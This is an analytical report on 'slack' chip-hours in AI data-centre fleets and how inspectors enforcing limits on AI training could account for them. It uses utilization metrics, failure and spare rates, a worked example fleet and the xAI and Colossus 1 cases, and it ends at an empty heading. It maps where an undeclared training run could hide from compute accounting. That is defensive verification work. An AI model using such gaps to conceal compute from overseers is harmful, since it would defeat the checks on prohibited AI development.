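# Idle Chips, Failed Runs and Research Clusters as Hiding Places for AI Compute

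## Slack in an AI fleet and how it is measured

Companies that train and sell large AI models own or rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. No fleet of that size spends every hour on products and planned training runs. Operators hold some chips back to replace broken ones and keep servers ready for the busy part of the day. Some training runs crash, and others finish but turn out useless. Researchers also use many chips for experiments that they describe in a line or two. These chip-hours, which no declared product or training run accounts for, are called slack. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.

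Slack is usually a financial concern, but it would matter for enforcement if a government or treaty limited the kinds of AI that developers may train. An inspector would then have to decide whether the chips reported as idle had been idle, whether the failed runs had been what the developer said they were, and how much forbidden training could have been done in the hours still in doubt.

### The rule and the balance

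In his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed a rule of this sort. Governments would close off systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level, but leave developers free to build what he calls Tool AI. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of permitted systems: a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous but narrow), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable), and AlphaGo (highly capable, but only at Go). An inspector could apply a simpler version of the rule, under which developers may build narrow tools but not autonomous general agents. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a variant in which regulators measure a system's agency and cap it, much as they set emission standards for cars.

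AI tools and agents train on the same chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a data centre is training a beneficial model or a criminal one, since both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He proposed ruling out a forbidden run partly by proving which runs took place. If the legitimate runs account for all the time the chips had available, there was no time for a forbidden one.

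Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out a procedure in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets inspectors verify it, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They call that argument non-trivial, and it is where slack causes most of the difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the general method compute accounting, which means estimating the sources of compute and its uses, then comparing the two. Aguirre puts this kind of accounting first among his measures, ahead of any cap on computation.

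In words, every hour that a chip was available must end up as work that the inspector has verified, as idleness that the inspector has verified, or as something still unexplained. As an equation:

**total chip-hours = declared work + verified idleness + unexplained remainder**

Total chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The inspector subtracts declared work from this total only after verifying it, so work that was falsely declared or can't be checked stays in the remainder. The remainder is the most chip-hours a hidden training run could have used on those chips, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

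All this assumes that the inspector knows about every chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes completeness (no chips are missing from the count) from correctness (the counted chips did what their owner declared). Secret data centres make the count incomplete. Slack would persist even with a perfect count, because it is a problem of correctness.

Chip-hours are a convenient unit because the industry already bills in them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for instance, proposes that cloud companies calculate how much arithmetic each customer did and check the result against the hours billed. Arithmetic is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Converting between chip-hours and FLOP requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips worked, and that assumption causes a good deal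 of trouble.

### Unused capacity and loosely described use

Slack in an AI fleet is either unused capacity or loosely described use. Unused capacity consists of chips that did no work, such as those in a powered-down spare server or in a chatbot's machines that sit idle overnight. The risk is that someone runs undeclared work on chips recorded as idle. Loosely described use is work recorded too vaguely to show what the chips computed, as when a developer writes off a training run after three weeks or logs a month of hours only as "research". Everyone agrees that this work took place, but it may be mislabeled.

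Proving that a chip was idle requires evidence that nothing ran on it during any hour of the period. A single visit reveals little about the other hours, and any gap in the record leaves the proof incomplete. Power measurements help because a GPU server (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip) draws only about 20% of its rated power when it has no work, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates cited by Smolaks (2025) in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*. Proof of idleness also gives away few trade secrets, because an idle chip has no model or data to expose. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) treats idleness as one of the states that an operator declares and an outside sensor can confirm from the electric current a chip draws. This approach seems right because idle time, like work, then counts in the compute balance only if it is measured,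 and an operator cannot claim it by leaving a line blank.

When a chip is busy, an inspector needs proof of what it ran. A reading of total power is much less useful here because it confirms only that the chip was working. To tell a narrow tool from a general agent, the inspector needs access to the code, the data or the resulting model. Shavit proposes that developers keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so that an inspector can compare the transcript with snapshots of the chips' memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds logs of the training data and reviews of training on monitored clusters to check for novel methods.

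Developers guard these things most closely, so clearing an hour of loosely described use will usually take more negotiation and labour than clearing an idle hour. The records may also be worse, since a team that has abandoned a run has little reason of its own to keep the files.

### Four ways for a chip to be in use

To fill in the balance, an inspector needs to know how many chips were in use, and people in the industry mean at least four things by "in use". A chip can be installed, meaning it sits in a server in the data centre. It can be powered, so it can accept work. It can be assigned, meaning the scheduler, the software that shares out the fleet, has given it to a job. And it can be computing efficiently, meaning the job gets a large part of the arithmetic the chip could in principle deliver.

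The usual measure of that last level is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*, a glossary entry from the chip-research firm, defines it as the operations that a model logically requires, divided by the peak operations that the hardware could deliver in the same stretch of clock time:

**MFU = FLOP the model needs ÷ (peak FLOP per second × number of chips × seconds)**

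MFU's numerator includes only operations that the model needs. Training software often recalculates an intermediate result because that is quicker than fetching it from memory, and MFU does not count the repeat. In practice MFU never comes near 100%, because chips wait for data from memory, from storage and from each other. Smolaks, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, gives 35% to 45% as the range for well-optimized models and says that results above 50% counted as state of the art in early 2025. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own AI chips, reports an outlier of 72% for one very large language model on 1,024 chips, after engineers had found a way to overlap communication with computation. A finished model that is generating text has a naturally low MFU, because the speed of the chip's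 memory limits it long before the speed of its arithmetic does.

The levels multiply. In a fleet of 1,000 installed chips, for example, 95% might have power, 80% of the powered chips might have a job, and those jobs might run at 40% MFU. Smolaks gives 80% as the average share of time that training servers are operational, and 40% is the middle of his MFU range. The 95% is only for illustration.

| Level | Share of the level before | Result |
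|---|---|---|
| Installed | – | 1,000 chips |
| Powered | 95% | 950 chips |
| Assigned to a job | 80% | 760 chips |
| Computing efficiently | 40% | the peak output of 304 chips |

The fleet delivers 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40, or about 30%, of its theoretical computing capacity. Only 240 chips are idle, with 50 lacking power and 190 waiting for a job. The rest of the shortfall is speed that the 760 busy chips lose to waiting and overhead. This loss equals the full output of 456 chips, but it is spread across the busy chips, so an inspector could not find 456 unused ones. The inspector's balance does not use the 30% figure. For it, the inspector needs proof of what ran on the 760 busy chips and proof that nothing ran on the 240 idle ones.

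Utilization figures are rarely labeled with the level they describe. Meta's figures of 83% and 85% for two of its research clusters, for example, refer to assigned chips, not MFU. The number engineers see most often is even vaguer. SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization* explains that standard monitoring tools report a chip as busy whenever a program is resident on it, even if the program occupies only one of the chip's many compute units. Smolaks notes that a chip can show 100% on this measure while it only moves data in and out of memory and does no computation.

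Wongpanich and colleagues went through the same confusion inside Google. A count of available chips misled them because a large job needs chips that connect in a particular shape, and the free ones may lie scattered across buildings. The share of chips assigned to jobs misled them because a chip can hold a job and be stuck waiting for data. The share of time in which a chip is active misled them too, since the activity may be redundant. Their replacement is a product of three fractions:

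- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once.
- Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that survives in a checkpoint.
- Program goodput is the ideal running time of the program divided by its actual running time.

This measure is useful to an engineer who wants more output, and an inspector could learn a lot from the logs behind it. However, runtime goodput leaves out any work done between the last checkpoint and a crash, because Google gets nothing from it. The chips were still computing during those hours, so an inspector has to add them back as loosely described use.

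### The xAI memo

In the spring of 2026, Business Insider reported on an internal memo at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had one of the largest known collections of Nvidia chips. In the memo, described in a story reposted as *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, the executive Michael Nicolls called the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months. The Information then reported, citing a person who had seen the data, that model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been around 11% in recent weeks on roughly 500,000 GPUs. Other outlets put the fleet at 550,000. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, though most competitors found it hard to pass 40%.

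Some coverage treated xAI's 11% MFU, a measure of speed, as the share of its chips in use. Mujtaba's headline was *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, and Girard wrote in *xAI's 11% GPU Utilization Explained* that 11 of every 100 GPUs were processing tasks and the rest were idle. When xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to its competitor Anthropic, the technology site KOCPC wrote that the machine had gone overnight from 11% utilization to full capacity. A change of tenant cannot raise MFU in that way. Even if Anthropic filled every chip with chatbot traffic, the MFU might well stay low, for the reason that applies to all text generation.

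The published accounts do not make clear whether xAI's 11% is an average over chips with jobs or over the whole fleet, including idle hours. The Information attributes the figure partly to idle time, because training is "bursty", with spikes of use followed by quieter periods in which researchers study the results and decide what to try next. If the average covers only chips with jobs, it does not measure idleness, and the number of idle chips could have been close to zero. If it covers the whole fleet, and xAI's jobs ran at the 40% that rivals achieve, then 11 ÷ 40, or 27.5%, of the chips were busy at a typical moment and 72.5%, or about 360,000 of 500,000, were idle. This estimate attributes the entire shortfall to idleness. For 89% of the chips to be idle, as the popular version has it, the busy chips would have had to run at 100% of their theoretical peak, which no training run does.

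A range of zero to 360,000 is too wide to be useful to an inspector. The memo's number cannot narrow it, but a scheduler's log of which chips had jobs would let the inspector do so in an afternoon.

The same ratio can also mislead in the opposite direction, by raising a false alarm. Suppose all of xAI's chips had been doing declared work at 11% MFU, and an inspector verified the amount of arithmetic in that work and converted it to chip-hours assuming a normal 40%. The declared work would explain only 27.5% of the chip-hours, and the rest would look unexplained even though nothing was hidden. Baker and colleagues foresee this kind of false alarm and note that a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A developer that uses its chips inefficiently will look suspicious to anyone who counts in FLOP, and its claim of inefficiency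 needs separate evidence.

*xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, reports that some teams reran completed tests to show higher usage. This is second-hand, and the motive was office politics. But a power meter and a scheduler's log would show such hours as busy, even though no product or planned run would account for them. An inspector would find them recorded as "tests" and would have to ask for the results.

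### What a survey of ordinary companies can tell

VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 81% of enterprises running AI in production in September 2026 said the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August. If the same were true of the companies that build the largest models, unused capacity would far exceed every other kind of slack and would be an inspector's main concern.

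It probably does not hold for them. VentureBeat's survey had 102 qualifying respondents, who worked at organizations with 100 or more employees or consulted for such organizations. These are mostly buyers of AI. A company that runs a support chatbot or a document search on a few servers has long quiet stretches and no queue of experiments to fill them. The sample is also small. Sampling error alone would give the 81% a margin of about eight percentage points either way, and the margin is somewhat wider in practice because only respondents with AI in production count towards that figure.

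The respondents gave their impression of how much was idle, not a measurement. In the same survey, 37% said they could not yet quantify the return on their AI infrastructure, and 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models had openly available weights. Smolaks finds that many AI teams do not know their GPU utilization and tend to overestimate it. If so, the true idle share at these companies could be larger than they think. "Idle" could also mean an unassigned chip, a chip waiting between two requests, or perhaps a chip that is working slowly.

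The little measurement available from a large developer suggests less slack. Wongpanich and colleagues found scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size on the part of Google's fleet that serves its internal work, even though the operators deliberately leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. Google was reporting on itself and has unusually mature scheduling software, and the xAI episode suggests that other companies may do much worse. Still, the figure was measured on the right kind of fleet. For a frontier developer, an inspector would do better to start with a small idle share and raise it if the logs show more than to start from VentureBeat's 81%.

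### An example fleet

Percentages hide how large these quantities are, so it helps to fix one fleet and use it throughout. The example fleet has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and the inspector watches it for 90 days. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, and serves to add up chips of different makes and ages. The fleet belongs to no actual company. Its total is

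**1,000,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 2.16 billion chip-hours**

One percent of 2.16 billion chip-hours is 21.6 million, equal to 10,000 chips running continuously for three months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of compute as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. By that definition, a one percent error in the balance is enough to hide a large-scale project.

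With the shares from the four-level example, 76% of the fleet's time, or 1.64 billion chip-hours, went to jobs, and the inspector needs proof of what ran. For the other 24%, or 518 million chip-hours, the inspector needs proof that nothing ran. Even if the inspector confirms 95% of each, 108 million chip-hours remain unexplained, equal to 50,000 chips for the full 90 days. About 82 million of those hours come from busy chips, roughly three times the 26 million from chips that were supposed to be idle.

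## Spare, broken and unpowered chips

A fleet's unused chips include broken chips, spares kept to replace them, and chips without power. Their numbers depend mostly on how often servers fail and how long repairs take, so an inspector can estimate them before looking at the operator's records.

### Why one fault stops thousands of chips

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips. The chips exchange results at every step, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so when one fails, the others wait. The job usually can't continue with one server fewer, because schedulers give such jobs all their chips at once or none, a practice called gang scheduling. The job has to stop, get a replacement server and resume from its last checkpoint.

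Faults that are rare on one server become routine in a job that uses hundreds. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) measured failures on two research clusters at Meta. Jobs on eight chips ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 chips for 7.9 hours. The paper projected about 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for running AI clusters.

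The Meta study covers 11 months, 4 million jobs and over 150 million chip-hours on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The A100 came out in 2020, so the figures are old, but they are still useful because they report failures relative to running time. The study is also the source of Meta's utilization figures, 83% for the larger cluster and 85% for the smaller. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per thousand node-days and the smaller one 2.34. A node-day is one server, here with eight chips, running for one day. A server therefore failed about once every five months on the larger cluster and about once every 14 months on the smaller one. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier workloads explain the difference, since staff also swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster.

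### From failed check to repair

Meta's servers run health checks every five minutes. If a check finds a serious fault, such as a GPU that no longer responds, the scheduler removes the server immediately and restarts its jobs elsewhere. If the fault is milder, the scheduler lets the current job finish before removing the server. In both cases, the server gets no new work until it passes every check.

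Repair can be simple but still take hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. Staff stop sending new jobs to the server, let the running ones finish and reboot it. If the server passes its health check, it goes back into service; otherwise it stays out until someone replaces the GPU. One memory error on an H100 needed only a reset, but the server was unavailable for 19 hours.

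Operators sometimes remove servers that still work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prioritizes quick removal over exact diagnosis. If it can't identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of machines that share a portion of the work, including the healthy ones. A scheduler entry that lists a server as removed is therefore weak evidence that the server could not compute. Operators can also leave faulty servers in service. Meta found 40 servers that kept causing failures although the ordinary checks and repairs had missed them. They made up 1.2% of the larger cluster and 1.7% of the smaller.

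### How many servers are out at once

The usual number of broken servers follows from how often they fail and how long they stay away:

**servers out of service = servers × failures per server per day × days to repair**

With eight chips to a server, the example fleet has 125,000 servers. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, about 810 of them would fail each day. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, assumes that hardware failures take three to five days to repair. That would put about 2,400 to 4,100 servers out of service at any moment, or 2% to 3% of the fleet. Over 90 days, the downtime would total 42 million to 70 million chip-hours.

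The result moves in proportion to the failure rate. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 4.9 per thousand node-days. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8.

| Failure rate taken from | Failures per 1,000 node-days | Servers out, 3-day repair | Servers out, 5-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, larger cluster | 6.50 | 2,400 (2.0%) | 4,100 (3.3%) |
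| Lablup, B200 cluster | 4.9 | 1,800 (1.5%) | 3,100 (2.5%) |
| Meta, smaller cluster | 2.34 | 900 (0.7%) | 1,500 (1.2%) |

All of these are upper estimates in one respect, because they treat every failure as a repair that takes days. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had error codes for which the first response is to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. A reset does not always fix the problem, and one server failed three times in six weeks. At ByteDance, GPU memory errors, missing GPUs and disk faults made up only about half a percent of the incidents logged over three months, although bad hardware also causes some of the vaguer, more common errors. Delta's records give the most direct comparison. Its servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time, and at that rate the example fleet would have only 750 to 875 servers out of service.

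The estimate could still be too low in a bad quarter. The failure rate on Meta's larger cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand node-days during the study. At the top of that range, with three-day repairs, 5% of the example fleet would be out of service. The spikes had causes such as a driver bug, a new health check and a handful of servers with bad network links, so few of those failures would have needed new parts. Repair time is less certain than the failure rate. Arfeen and colleagues chose three to five days for a simulation and remark that this may be short for hardware in high demand. If replacement parts took ten days to arrive, twice as many servers would be out at any time as with five-day repairs. An inspector should use the fleet's own failures and repair times for the 90 days, and use the figures above only to check whether the operator's account is plausible.

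Breakage also leaves much of the idleness unexplained. Even if broken servers made up 3.3% of the larger Meta cluster, they would account for only about a fifth of the 17% that had no job.

### Hot and cold spares

A cold spare is switched off or lacks the software for the job. A hot spare, which some engineers call a warm standby, is switched on, has passed its tests and can join a run almost immediately.

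ByteDance keeps spare machines on warm standby for its large training runs. It uses past failures to estimate how many machines are likely to fail together, and holds enough spares to cover all but the worst 1% of cases. In its tests that meant two spares for a job on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. Each standby machine checks itself, installs the job's software and goes into a low-power sleep. When another machine fails, the standby wakes and takes its place, and the job restarts up to 11 times faster than if the scheduler had requeued it. ByteDance doesn't hold enough spares for the rare failure of a network switch, which can take out 32 machines together, so it starts up replacements for the shortfall.

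Four spares per 1,024 machines is 0.4%. If the example fleet ran only jobs of that size, it would keep about 490 servers on standby, or 8.4 million chip-hours over 90 days. The fleet would have far fewer standby servers than broken ones.

Lablup's cluster had a larger reserve, with three spare servers for a training job on 60, or 5%. ByteDance's standbys only have to cover the gap until the system prepares more machines from a large production fleet, whereas Lablup's spares had to replace broken servers until those returned to service. The spares were also often busy. When operators distrusted a server, they gave it a small separate job so that the scheduler would not choose it for the training job, and this sometimes used up the reserve. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of all absences from the training job, including these exclusions.

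Published estimates of the necessary reserve are even higher. An early version of the Delta study simulated a month of training on 800 GPUs, with a 1% chance per hour that a GPU fails and 40 minutes to recover. It concluded that the operator would need 20% more GPUs, or 160 spares. With a five-minute recovery, the operator would need 5% more.

An operator could quote the 20% to defend a large idle reserve, but an inspector should not accept it. If the 1% applies to each GPU, it is about 300 times the failure rate per chip on Meta's larger cluster. Even then, the formula for servers out of service gives an average of only five GPUs down (800 × 0.01 × two-thirds of an hour). A reserve has to cover bad days as well as average ones, but a 20% reserve would be 160 GPUs, about 30 times that average. Cui and colleagues later replaced the 20% with 5%, the reserve that would keep a job available 99.9%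 of the time at Delta's measured reliability.

An inspector also has to avoid granting the same allowance twice. Suppose an operator buys 105 servers for a job that needs 100. When two break and two spares replace them, five servers are still idle, two broken and three spare. If the reserve exists to cover repairs, it already includes the broken servers, so an operator that claims 5% for spares and another 3% for breakage needs to show that it holds both.

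Some training needs no idle spares. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to handle failures in reinforcement learning, the method behind most agent training. Some machines generate attempts at a task while others update the model. If an updating machine fails, the system can stop a generating machine and reassign it to updating, provided the two are of the same type and in the same data centre. This does not work when generating and updating must proceed in lockstep. Where it does work, a large idle reserve for reinforcement learning would need some other justification.

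### Tightly coupled chips

In newer hardware, a single fault can affect more chips. Nvidia's DGX GB200 rack joins 72 chips through a copper backplane, with four chips on each of 18 compute trays, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware* documentation. Developers like such racks because more chips can share the work of a single layer of the model. But when one chip fails, all the chips sharing that work may drop out of the job. Kokolis and colleagues expected these machines to change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists backplane downtime among the GB200's reliability problems.

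Arfeen and colleagues calculated the effect for a cluster of about 32,000 chips that work in groups of 64. If 0.1% of the chips have failed at random, the share of groups with at least one failed chip is

**1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%**

so availability falls to 94%. About 33 broken chips put some 2,000 out of use, and nearly all of those 2,000 are in working order. In a simulated 15-day period with failure rates from Llama 3's training, more than 0.1% of the chips were down 81% of the time. To keep the job at full size throughout, the operator would have needed about 2,500 spare chips, or 7.6%.

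For the example fleet, a 6% loss would be 130 million chip-hours, about twice the highest estimate for broken servers in the table. The 6% figure comes from a simulation, though, and operators have ways to reduce the loss. The same study proposes letting a damaged group continue with its remaining chips, say 62 out of 64, which cuts the loss in training speed to 3% or less. It also proposes lending stranded healthy chips to less urgent jobs. An inspector would then find those chips in use and would need to know what they were running.

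Another remedy is to keep spares inside the rack. In a 72-chip rack, a group of 64 chips fills 16 trays and leaves two trays, or eight chips (11% of the rack), to replace any that fail. If the whole example fleet sat in such racks and every operator worked this way, the spare trays would amount to 240 million chip-hours, more than twice as much as a 5% reserve of spare servers. That figure is calculated from the size of the rack, and some operators may well use all 72 chips. An inspector would need to ask how many chips in each rack the jobs use, because this could matter more than the number of broken servers.

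### Chips that wait for electricity

Chips can also arrive before there is anywhere to plug them in. In a podcast interview in autumn 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had an inventory of such chips, without saying how many, and that it was short of powered buildings, not chips.

If 50,000 of the example fleet's chips sat in a warehouse for the full 90 days, they would add 108 million chip-hours of idleness, more than all the broken servers. This idleness would also be the easiest to verify, because the chips need so much power to run. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 50,000 chips would need more than 60 megawatts before any cooling, and a building without that supply could not run them all.

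Stored chips are a risk because an operator could move them to an undeclared site. They would then be missing from the count, and no workload records at the declared sites would reveal them. The inspector should therefore add each chip to the total on the day it arrives, mark it as unpowered, and check serial numbers and seals at intervals. If chips were counted only once they were switched on, the operator would decide when the inspector learned of them.

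### What an inspector can see in each state

| State of the chip | How soon it could work | What an inspector can see |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | After installation at a powered site | Serial numbers and unbroken seals |
| Installed, no power | When the operator connects it | A disconnected supply, or a meter at zero |
| Broken | After repair | A missing part, or a test that fails again |
| Removed on suspicion | Possibly at once | Power draw, and a test that it may well pass |
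| Warm standby | Within minutes | A low, steady power draw and no assigned job |
| Healthy, in a damaged group | At once, on other work | Power draw, and a faulty chip in the same group |

A chip can't compute without power, so proof that its power stayed off throughout a period is enough to show that it did no work in that time. If a server is said to be broken, the inspector can repeat the test it failed, but only while the fault lasts. After a reboot clears the fault, the inspector has to rely on what the health check recorded at the time.

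A hot spare is the hardest of these to confirm as idle hour by hour, because it has power, a network connection and working software so that it can start quickly. ByteDance puts its standbys to sleep, which helps because a machine that wakes will draw more power, and its waking should coincide with a failure elsewhere in the fleet. Lablup's spares would fail this test for innocent reasons, since many of them were running small jobs. An inspector would have to count those hours as used capacity and ask what the jobs had computed.

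## Capacity held for peaks in demand

A company that sells access to its models may have more chips idle between peaks in demand than it keeps as spares in case servers break. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so its operator can't prepare answers in advance and needs enough chips for the busiest hour. The rest of the time, some of those chips sit idle unless the operator uses them for other work.

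### The peak reserve

The share of a service's peak capacity that its customers leave free, on average, is

**peak reserve = 1 − average load ÷ peak load**

A service that needs 1,000 chips in its busiest hour and 800 on average has a reserve of 20%. No chips are free at the peak, but well over 200 may be free in the middle of the night. The size of the reserve also depends on the period measured. Over 90 days, the peak is the busiest hour of the busiest day, so quiet weekends and growing traffic both make the reserve larger than it would be over a single day.

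Services also need spare capacity because requests arrive irregularly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a year at a one-megawatt data centre that served a language model, with a fixed number of servers and a limit on delays. About 3% of requests went unprocessed when the site averaged 60% utilization, and 15% went unprocessed at 80%. A site can therefore have an average of 40% of its capacity unused over a year and still fail to process some requests.

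Operators can also ration use at peak times. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic, short of chips in spring 2026, imposed aggressive caps on use, and some subscribers had lower limits at peak hours. Rationing flattens the load curve, so two companies with identical customers could hold quite different amounts of spare capacity.

### DeepSeek's day and night

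Few companies publish the load on a real service. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, did so for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Its two main models, V3 and R1, occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average:

**1 − 226.75 ÷ 278 ≈ 18.4%**

Each node held eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, so the service used 2,224 chips at its peak and 1,814 on average. The difference of 410 chips came to 9,840 chip-hours over the day. DeepSeek ran the service on all its nodes in the daytime and moved some to research and training at night rather than leaving them idle.

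The figure covers one weekday at one company. It counts every node assigned to the service, whether or not it was full, which may be why DeepSeek's reserve looks so much smaller than the simulation would suggest. The 18.4% measures what the company could release for other work, and the nodes it kept probably had some spare capacity too.

Other services may have a wider gap. *Structural GPU waste in DeepSeek-R1 inference anyone else measuring this*, a post on the forum of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, applies an equivalent formula to production data from Alibaba and gets 44%. One person's calculation deserves little weight, but the explanation is plausible. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so each request occupies chips for longer and a burst of requests piles up. The post suggests sharing chips among several models, which should help when their busy periods differ.

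To apply DeepSeek's share to the example fleet, an inspector needs to know how much of the fleet serves users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. If half the example fleet served users at the peak, an 18.4% reserve would average 92,000 chips. Over 90 days that is 199 million chip-hours, which is 9% of the fleet's total and nearly three times the highest estimate for broken servers.

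### Filling the quiet hours

DeepSeek's method of moving chips to training does not depend on customers. A company can also use pricing to persuade customers to shift their use to other times. Since 16 August 2026, DeepSeek has charged twice as much at peak hours as at other times. Fortune (2026) reported a peak price of $1.32 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek still listed peak rates in late September, when *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) used them to estimate the cost of its experiments.

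The tariff also roughly shows when demand is highest. According to APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to AI models, the peak periods run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. These are office hours in Beijing, 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. APIYI points out that even the off-peak price is higher than the old one, having risen from $0.28 to $0.66 for output from the V4 Flash model. The surcharge on busy hours still gives customers a reason to move work that can wait.

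Much of that work is batch processing, in which a customer submits a large set of requests and doesn't need the answers right away. A company might want summaries of a million documents by the morning. The operator can run such jobs whenever chips are free and charge less for them.

Subscribers who pay a flat fee respond to usage limits rather than prices. For two weeks in March 2026, Anthropic doubled the limits on most plans except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. US Eastern time on weekdays (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Those hours are morning in America and afternoon in Europe. Demand for a service with customers on several continents should vary less over the day than demand for one whose customers share a time zone, but it evidently still has peaks.

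### The 2026 market in surplus capacity

An operator with chips to spare for months can rent them out. On 6 May 2026, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* announced that Anthropic would lease the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the example fleet. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

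The lease let one company use another's surplus chips to meet peak demand. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the chips would serve its Pro and Max subscribers. On the same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, and stopped lowering the limits during peak hours for those two plans.

There are two accounts of why SpaceX had a whole site to spare, and both could be true. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that the company had already moved training to a newer site, Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled to use the older site, with its ageing network and mix of chip generations, and had met delays in linking it to campuses more than ten miles away. If Bloomberg is right, an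 inspector should be wary when an operator says it can't use some of its chips, because Anthropic was willing to rent the chips SpaceX had struggled with, at a reported $1.25 billion a month, or just under $8 per chip-hour.

The public record does not show who used which Colossus 1 chips on which days during the handover; only the two companies' logs could show that. Anthropic expected access "within the month", and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by 1 June. In the 26 days after the announcement, Colossus 1 could have delivered about 172 million chip-hours, nearly as much as the example fleet's peak reserve for a quarter. The chips may have been busy throughout, and Anthropic may have taken them over in stages. Willison wondered whether several older Grok models, which xAI retired on 15 May, had been running there.

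In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers they didn't need. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, cites a broker who said a well-known startup had begun reselling capacity even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their chips between training runs.

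Anthropic also cut back and will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news item on a SemiAnalysis report from November. SpaceX is looking for new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, some 23% below the going rate, and has cut rents on small clusters of newer Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%. It is less clear whether the whole market is weak. McKay notes that published rental indexes were holding fairly steady, but they mostly cover specialist cloud companies, not the much larger general ones.

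When a tenant sublets a chip, the owner, the tenant and the tenant's customer may each assume that one of the others will declare the work. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It would be safer to count each chip once, at its site, then assign every hour to whoever had use of it and record the dates of each lease.

### Whether cost removes the slack

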